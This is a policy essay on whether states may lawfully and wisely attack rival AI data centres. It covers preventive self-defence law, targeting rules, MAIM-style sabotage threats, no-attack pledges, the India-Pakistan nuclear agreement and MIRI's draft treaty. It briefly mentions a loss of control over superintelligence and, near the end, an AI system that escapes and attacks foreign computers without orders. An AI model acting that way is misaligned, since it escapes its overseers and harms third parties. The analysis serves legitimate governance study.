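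Those who think a state may defend itself before an attack has begun usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River at night and burned the ship at its American mooring, killing at least one American. In 1841 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be reasonable and not excessive. Britain accepted this standard but maintained that the raid had met it.

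A government that bombs a data centre months before a training run finishes has plenty of time to deliberate. A pre-committed attack fits the *Caroline* standard especially badly, because the government decides years ahead that nothing else will work. It could comply by rechecking the alternatives before attacking, but then it would not really be committed.

Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, but twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, in which it strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council also said that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspection. Britain's ambassador found no instant or overwhelming need for the attack. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, voted for the resolution only because she thought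 Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The Council imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced few consequences for breaking the law.

The Bush administration tried to widen the exception in its 2002 National Security Strategy. It argued that lawyers had usually looked for visible preparations for an attack, such as a mobilising army, and that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. Lee replied that the new dangers strengthened the case for attacking, but not enough to justify it, because each preventive war gives other states a precedent and a pretext. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its legal case relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions.

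The law is unsettled. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, finds that the rules on timing continue to evolve, particularly for terrorist groups and weapons of mass destruction. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, argue that self-defence may sometimes rightly extend to earlier attacks on rogue states, but this extension would not obviously cover China. Kissinger, in *The Rules on Preventive Force*, held that preventive force has no place in relations with an established nuclear power, which might strike first if it thought its weapons were vulnerable.

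The rule on threats is clearer. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. A president who publicly vows to bomb a rival's data centres in peacetime may therefore already be breaking the UN Charter.

Legal advice may not stop a leader from ordering a preventive attack. *Striking First* (2003) argues that international law has rarely, if ever, stopped governments from starting wars, and that they mostly use it to justify decisions made for other reasons. The law can still affect which attack they choose and who helps them. For instance, Kennedy's government got the support of the Organization of American States before the quarantine of Cuba began.

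### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Once fighting starts, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack. It applies equally to both sides, so whether a target is lawful does not depend on whether the state attacking it is acting in self-defence or breaking the Charter.

An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. "Purpose" here means future use. Any other object is civilian. The common term "dual-use" has no formal legal meaning, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains.

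Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres led lawyers to apply these rules to the cloud. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds a serious case for treating a data centre as a military objective if it supports intelligence processing, operational planning or AI-enabled targeting. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* agrees, but stresses that Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not make every Amazon building a target. The attacker needs evidence about the particular building and should presume it is civilian if in doubt. Iran said it aimed to find out what role the data centres played, but an attacker has to establish this before it attacks.

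This matters for AGI because, to qualify as a target, a data centre must itself be in military use, or almost certain to be in future. Having once trained a model that an army now uses is not enough. A data centre from which the Chinese army is about to run its drones would qualify, but one where a company is training a general-purpose model probably would not, even if analysts expect the army to find uses for the model.

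Attacks on American data centres might be easier to justify. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all provide cloud services to the Pentagon, which generally requires contractors to keep its data inside the United States. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin trace the growing use of force against dual-use objects largely to the United States, beginning with its attacks on Iraqi bridges and electrical infrastructure in 1991. If China took the same broad approach, the United States would find it awkward to object.

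Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a data centre runs a military planning system on some servers and stores a hospital's records on the others. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so in their view the attacker need not count the loss of the hospital's servers as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count it. The attacker would also have to consider a more precise method, such as a cyberattack that disables only the military system.

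On either view, the attacker must count people killed or injured in or near the building, and patients who foreseeably come to harm because their hospital loses its records. It need not count the inconvenience of a banking app that stops working. It must also realistically assess the advantage it would gain from the attack, which may be small if copies of the data exist elsewhere, or if a model's developers keep saved versions in another city.

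Lawyers disagree about the legality of the Iranian strikes. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes, while a Just Security analysis says there is too little public information for a definitive judgement. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, but leaves open whether staff running a dual-use data centre could count as doing so.

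The law of war's proportionality test weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Preventing a loss of control over AI that would kill everyone may be the best moral reason for an attack, but it may count for little in this test because it is not obviously a military advantage.

### Could seeking superintelligence be an act of war?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, that its pursuit of superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that sabotage could then be a proportionate way to preserve a balance of power. They admit that few people see it this way yet, but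 expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

Their claim is weak as a description of current law. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and building something dangerous is not an armed attack. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that international law limits a state's armaments only if the state has accepted a limit, for instance by treaty. Norms may change, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but states that want a rule against building superintelligence could agree on one without attacking each other first.

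Their moral argument is stronger, at least against a government that openly seeks to dominate everyone else. But it is hard to decide which governments are doing that. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that a temporary lead in AI "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Chinese officials could cite this as evidence of an American bid for dominance, and American officials would say that the head of a private company was describing a way to keep democracies safe. Each government could then justify its own sabotage as self-defence.

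The term "act of war" also doesn't suit a project that is only reckless. Hendrycks and Khoja rightly say that if a country began an intelligence recursion, even its allies would be alarmed, because they too would suffer if the country lost control of it. If Britain did this, the United States would have good reason to demand that it stop, but it would be strange to say that Britain had attacked the United States.

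Rehman and his colleagues are right that the threat is coercive, but the threat of arrest is coercive too. Whether coercion is justified depends on what the target is doing and who has the authority to stop it. A state that threatens a rival while running a similar project at home has a weak claim to that authority.

### Preventive force under international control

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose allowing preventive force under rules that hold states accountable, rather than banning it completely or letting each state use it as it likes. A state that wanted to attack would have to make a contract with a diverse group of states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to let an impartial body judge the attack afterwards. That body would check whether the state's earlier claims were accurate and its action proportionate, and the state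 could face sanctions if it had been wrong. States that opposed the attack would also have to answer for what they had said. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could put its case to a coalition of democracies with its own accountability rules.

This scheme would address several of Luban's worries. A government would have less reason to exaggerate if it had to defend its evidence in public and faced penalties for its mistakes. If the scheme had existed in 2003, the United States could have faced sanctions over its claims about Iraqi weapons.

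Lee rejected the proposal in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005). His general objection to such schemes, set out in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, is that rules against war work best when they draw a bright line, such as "Do not use force first". Permission to attack under certain conditions depends on judgements that are controversial and open to bias. A panel of states may be less biased than a single government, but it will still have to make those judgements.

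AI makes the scheme harder to use. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and China would hardly regard a coalition of democracies as impartial. Presenting the evidence would also warn the target, which could copy its model to other sites before the vote. A review afterwards might find too little surviving evidence to judge whether the attack had been justified.

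The scheme would work better alongside a treaty that limits the size of training runs. Inspectors could then report that a country had exceeded the limit, which is much easier to establish than how dangerous its project might become. A country that had signed also could not claim it had not been warned. But a country such as North Korea might never sign, and the Council would then have to decide whether to use force against it for breaking a limit it had never accepted.

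## Could a government promise never to do it?

A government that thinks a preventive attack on a rival's data centres would be wrong, illegal or useless could rule one out. It would benefit only if the rival believed it. Such promises are hard to believe, as threats are, because the government will face the decision again when the rival's project is nearly finished, perhaps under a different president.

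In the game, a defender that gets −15 from striking and −10 from accepting doesn't want to strike, so it can easily promise not to. A defender that gets −8 from striking gains 2 by breaking its promise, so the promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 2. If the rival's success would mean a loss of 50 instead of 10, the penalty would have to be more than 42. The more a government fears its rival's AI, the less the rival can rely on its promise, and the rival can only guess how strong that fear is.

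### Four ways to rule it out

A leader can decide privately never to order the attack. In 1983 Robert McNamara revealed that as defence secretary he had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and that he believed they had accepted this. NATO's public policy was that it might use them first. A leader gives up almost nothing by making such a decision privately, and it could prevent a disaster if the crisis came. It also preserves whatever deterrence the public threat provides. But a rival that doesn't know about the decision has just as much reason to hide its data centres as before, and the next president may never hear of it.

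A public pledge is riskier for the government, because breaking it would damage the government's reputation and allies who rely on its protection may object to the pledge. The rival will look for behaviour that matches the words, such as published military doctrine or an end to exercises that rehearse the attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that Washington make this official doctrine. He also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that it doesn't seem to be planning to subjugate anyone. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

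A binding agreement gives each government a reason not to attack, because an attack would free the other to attack in return. Reaching one would take a long negotiation and probably concessions on other matters, and governments could still withdraw. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and President Trump withdrew it from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. Congress could make such attacks harder by refusing to fund them, but a later Congress could reverse that decision.

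A government's promise would be most convincing if it gave up the means to break it. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 shorter- and intermediate-range missiles while each other's inspectors watched, and neither could have rebuilt them quickly. No similar step is available for strikes on data centres, because the aircraft and missiles that could hit one have many other uses. A government could remove the hacking tools it has planted in a rival's power grid, but the rival could not check that they were all gone.

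Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, a government that promised not to attack such targets would be giving up less than it seems. The promise would still matter for the few very large sites that a handful of missiles could destroy.

### When renouncing is better than keeping the option

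A rival that expects an attack has reason to bury its data centres, keep inspectors out and hide its progress, which makes false alarms more likely. It may also strike first. A believable promise not to attack would remove its reasons for doing so. But a rival that expects no response may race, and a government that makes this promise loses the leverage that MAIM's supporters want to use to obtain inspections.

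These arguments are about different kinds of rival. An ambitious rival wants to dominate and will race unless it is frightened into stopping. A fearful rival would rather develop AI slowly and openly, but will race in secret if it expects an attack. Suppose the defender loses 10 if the rival races in secret, the same as when the rival succeeded in the game, and only 2 if the rival develops AI slowly and openly. Let *f* be the chance that the rival is fearful, *d* the chance that a threat makes an ambitious rival slow down, and *b* the chance that a fearful rival believes a promise.

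If the defender keeps its threat, it saves 8 when the rival is ambitious and gives way, so its expected loss is 10 − 8*d*(1 − *f*). If it renounces the attack, it saves 8 when the rival is fearful and believes the promise, so its expected loss is 10 − 8*bf*. Renouncing is better if

*f* > *d*/(*d* + *b*).

| Threat slows an ambitious rival | Fearful rival believes the promise | Renounce if the rival is more likely than this to be fearful |
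|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 10% | 25% | 29% |

An official who thinks China is mainly afraid of American dominance should therefore lean towards renouncing the threat, provided Beijing would take the promise seriously. An official who expects Beijing to dismiss any American promise should usually keep the threat, even if she also thinks Beijing is probably afraid.

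The risk of war strengthens the case for a promise. Suppose a rival that still expects an attack has a 5 percent chance of striking first, and that the defender would lose 200 in the war. A promise the rival believes then saves 18 instead of 8. When *d* and *b* are equal, the break-even point falls from 50 percent to 31 percent.

A defender could combine the two by threatening to attack if the rival refuses inspections and promising not to if it allows them. Schelling pointed out that any threat needs a promise of this kind, because "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. In the example, with *d* and *b* at 25 percent and *f* at 50 percent, the defender's expected loss is 9 if it only threatens or only renounces, and 8 if it combines them this way. This gain disappears if the rival suspects that the inspectors are choosing targets.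 In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis similarly sees potential in combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that the benefits of AI will be shared.

### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. American officials have never relied on this. In 2020 the admiral in charge of American nuclear forces told the Senate that he could drive a truck through the policy. When a Chinese defence white paper left out the promise in 2013, foreign analysts wondered whether the policy had changed, and Chinese officers had to explain that it hadn't.

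For decades China supported its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first by keeping a small arsenal and storing most of its warheads apart from its missiles. These practices were better evidence than the pledge itself because they would have made a surprise attack slow to prepare and easier to notice. That evidence has weakened as China has built hundreds of new missile silos and, according to the Pentagon, begun preparing some forces to launch on warning of an attack.

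The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. East German military documents that came to light after the Cold War suggested that the Warsaw Pact had nonetheless planned for early nuclear use in Europe. Russia dropped the promise in 1993. India still has a no-first-use policy, but in 2003 it made an exception for chemical and biological attacks. Its defence minister said in 2019 that what happens in future would depend on the circumstances.

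The United States has repeatedly considered promising not to use nuclear weapons first, and has rejected the idea each time. President Obama considered it in 2016, when Japan and other allies worried it would leave them exposed to a conventional attack. The Biden administration's 2022 review found that the risk would be unacceptable. A promise not to attack data centres should be easier for allies to accept, since few of them depend on the threat of such attacks for protection.

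No nuclear-armed state has broken a no-first-use promise, but the states that made no such promise haven't used nuclear weapons since 1945 either, so the promises may have made little difference. The Chinese case suggests that a rival will judge a promise mostly by how forces are deployed. A promise not to attack data centres would be hard to judge this way, because much of the preparation would be invisible. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in the networks of power, water and transport companies, apparently so that they could disrupt those services in a crisis. While such hackers are there, Washington has little reason to believe a Chinese promise not to commit sabotage, and Beijing presumably suspects American hackers of the same thing.

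### The agreement between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have an agreement much closer to a ban on attacking data centres. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistani officials feared that India would do the same to their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December 1985, Pakistan's military ruler Zia ul-Haq and Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi agreed orally not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The two governments signed a written agreement on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in January 1991.

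The text is very short and says each country must refrain from any action, direct or indirect, aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other. Every 1 January, the countries exchange lists of their installations with latitudes and longitudes. There are no inspections or penalties. In the first exchange, in 1992, each reportedly left out an enrichment plant that the other knew about.

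They have exchanged lists every January since then, including after the 1999 war in the Kargil district of Kashmir, during the military standoff of 2001 and 2002, and after the air strikes of 2019. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India suspended a 1960 treaty on sharing river water, and Pakistan said it might suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. In May the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days, but they still exchanged lists on 1 January 2026.

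During the fighting in May, India struck an air base at Sargodha, a few kilometres from the Kirana Hills, where outside analysts believe Pakistan may store nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had hit the hills. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation. The lists are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the hills were on them. An agreement that protects particular buildings doesn't prevent a near miss, or a mistaken belief that someone has broken it.

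India and Pakistan have other good reasons not to attack each other's reactors. Fallout could drift back over the border, and both have had nuclear weapons since at least 1998. Their agreement may therefore have prevented very little. But it does show that two hostile governments can keep a narrow promise without first trusting each other, even while breaking off almost all other cooperation.

### What an agreement on data centres would need

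An American-Chinese version could copy the short text and the annual lists, but deciding which sites to protect would be harder. There are thousands of data centres, so the two governments would probably set a minimum size. They would also have to say whether the agreement covers chip factories, power stations that supply a protected site, and data centres abroad. An American company's data centre in the Emirates might matter as much to Washington as one in Texas, and a chip factory in Taiwan matters to both governments.

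Sabotage by hackers is a bigger difficulty because a spoiled training run may look like a software bug, whereas India and Pakistan can rely on an air raid being obvious. A ban limited to missiles and bombs would be easier to enforce and would still prohibit the most dangerous attacks, but it might make hacking look permitted. If the agreement did cover hacking, each government would need a quick way to ask the other about a suspicious failure, and some reason to believe the answer.

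A rival could use the lists to choose targets. This matters little for a giant building that satellites can already see, but a government might leave out a secret military site, as India and Pakistan reportedly left out enrichment plants. In a war, neither army would want to spare a data centre that was directing enemy drones. The agreement would be most useful before a war, when a government might be tempted to attack a site for what it might produce.

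Such an agreement would also protect dangerous projects. Bombing Kahuta would have spread uranium and perhaps started a war, but leaving it alone did not risk an accident that could kill everyone. A government that thinks its rival is about to lose control of a superintelligence would be promising not to intervene. It might reasonably refuse unless the rival accepted limits on what it builds.

### How the attack returns as enforcement

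A government that has renounced the attack may agree to it again as a way to enforce limits on AI. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a full draft of an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt work on superintelligence. Under Article XII, a party with "credible evidence" that any government or group is breaking the rules to build superintelligence, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions", even against a country outside the agreement. These include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

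The draft restricts Protective Actions, which must be "necessary and proportionate" and "a last resort". Except in an emergency, a government must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must state publicly which assets it is attacking and when it will stop. It may not annex or permanently occupy territory. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives it considerable discretion. The other parties agree not to regard a measured action as a provocation or "undertake reprisals or sanctions on that basis".

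Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave all this unsaid. They made it explicit because they think deterrence is central to the plan and works better when everyone knows the consequences. Writing it down also let them add limits on misuse.

Their red line is much easier to detect than the start of an intelligence recursion. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what they say DeepSeek used for R1. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. To cheat on a large scale, a country would have to throw the inspectors out or build a secret data centre, and either would be better evidence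 than a satellite photograph of cooling towers.

The decision to attack is less well controlled. A party doesn't need anyone's permission to take Protective Actions. An Executive Council reviews them afterwards, but its first members are the United States and China, and according to MIRI it acts by unanimous consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. Surprise inspections also need the Council's consensus. China could therefore refuse an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence, which can raise false alarms. The draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for the accuser to wait, but they concede that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

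The rule against reprisals is hard to believe between the United States and China. China would have to promise in advance not to treat an American missile strike on a data centre near Shanghai as a provocation, then keep that promise just after concluding that the United States was wrong, or after being caught cheating. The rule is more plausible for a third country. If the United States disabled a secret site in North Korea, an earlier Chinese promise not to retaliate could make a wider war less likely.

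North Korea would have promised nothing, but staying out of the agreement would not protect it, because Article XII also covers countries that never signed. Joining and then leaving wouldn't help either, because a country has to give 12 months' notice, during which the others may take steps to make sure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003. Smaller countries may see the agreement as two powers giving themselves permission to bomb everyone else. Scher and colleagues would answer that superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, including countries that didn't sign.

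A government that signed this draft could not also promise never to attack a data centre. It could promise to attack only to enforce a limit that both it and its rival had accepted. The rival could accept that more easily than a threat that depends on another country's fears, because it would know what to avoid. But the exception could make the promise meaningless if each government judges the evidence alone. The promise could require an independent body to find first that a measurable limit had been broken, but this would take time that the attacker might not have.

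In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still said that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Root found that shared risks might lead rivals to cooperate, but the players in his models know what they stand to gain or lose. Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed that superintelligence is dangerous enough to give up.

### If the threat of sabotage is all there is

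*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which, without an agreement, countries keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects. MAIM is one version. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether this regime is likely or how stable it would be. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low for a coordinated halt, their preferred outcome.

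Their main condition for stability is that countries can detect and stop a dangerous project before it breaks out, meaning that it secretly gets past the permitted level of AI. Suppose a hidden project needs 12 months, and a rival needs four months to notice it, three to decide what to do and one to act. That leaves four months to spare. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. If computing is what limits the project, after one year of such progress the same hidden chips could do the job in four months, before the rival had decided what to do. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although they call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea.

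Laboratory security also has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and, if necessary, interfere, as Barnett and Scher point out. Probably no one could maintain that balance, because a criminal gang may be able to use the same hole as Chinese intelligence.

Governments could make a Threat of Sabotage regime more stable by cooperating. They could allow more monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher note that with such changes the regime starts to resemble the agreement they prefer. They also think an agreement could turn into a Threat of Sabotage regime if one side were caught cheating.

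They also argue that even if the United States and China could convince each other that neither sought domination, both countries might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Any promise not to attack can calm a fearful rival, but it doesn't make either country's engineers more careful.

### Needing the attack less

A government can also make its promise more believable by reducing what it stands to lose from a rival's success. In the game, when that loss is cut from 50 to 10, the penalty needed to make the government keep its promise falls from more than 42 to just over 2.

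This is the attraction of the AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published for RAND in April 2026. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is a serious danger to the United States. Their strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when each superpower could ride out an attack and still respond. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. Frelinger and Mueller say they want to avoid disaster however AI develops and leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than win the race or slow it down.

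Washington could begin without Beijing's consent. Protecting data centres would also discourage a Chinese attack by removing some of the ways to carry one out. But the strategy depends on the assumption that a country can survive being second. Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still deter a superintelligent rival supports this, at least for large nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues are much less confident about defence. They expect AI to produce some weapons that are cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defence eventually wins, they think attackers may be ahead for a while. For instance, AI systems might be able to break into power grids before other AI systems had repaired them all.

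Another weakness is that protecting the AI industry takes years, and a rival that counts on being able to sabotage it would see its chance disappearing. Similar situations have tempted governments to attack in the past. The United States could reduce the danger by first protecting its nuclear forces and power grid, because a rival has less reason to see those measures as preparation for a bid for dominance. Resilience against China also would not protect against a superintelligence that nobody controls, so someone who mainly fears that outcome will think Frelinger and Mueller have left the worst danger unaddressed.

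Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds promises of restraint, better intelligence about Chinese AI, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. It relies on AI progress being gradual and uneven. If one country suddenly pulled ahead, he hopes resilience would soften the shock, but the promises not to attack would be hardest to keep then.

Talking is easier than any of these measures, and the United States and China have begun. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which at least on paper rules out a fully automatic response. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China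 called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

A channel like this could help if a training run fails and the president wants to know whether Beijing was responsible. It could also carry a warning that an AI system had escaped and was attacking foreign computers without orders. But it will only work if someone answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

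MIRI sketches a gradual path to its proposed agreement. The two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Washington and Beijing have announced a channel but have not made the promise, and nothing they have announced requires them to warn each other of training runs. Their next exchange is due by November 2026. In early October it was still too soon to tell whether they would discuss attacks on data centres.
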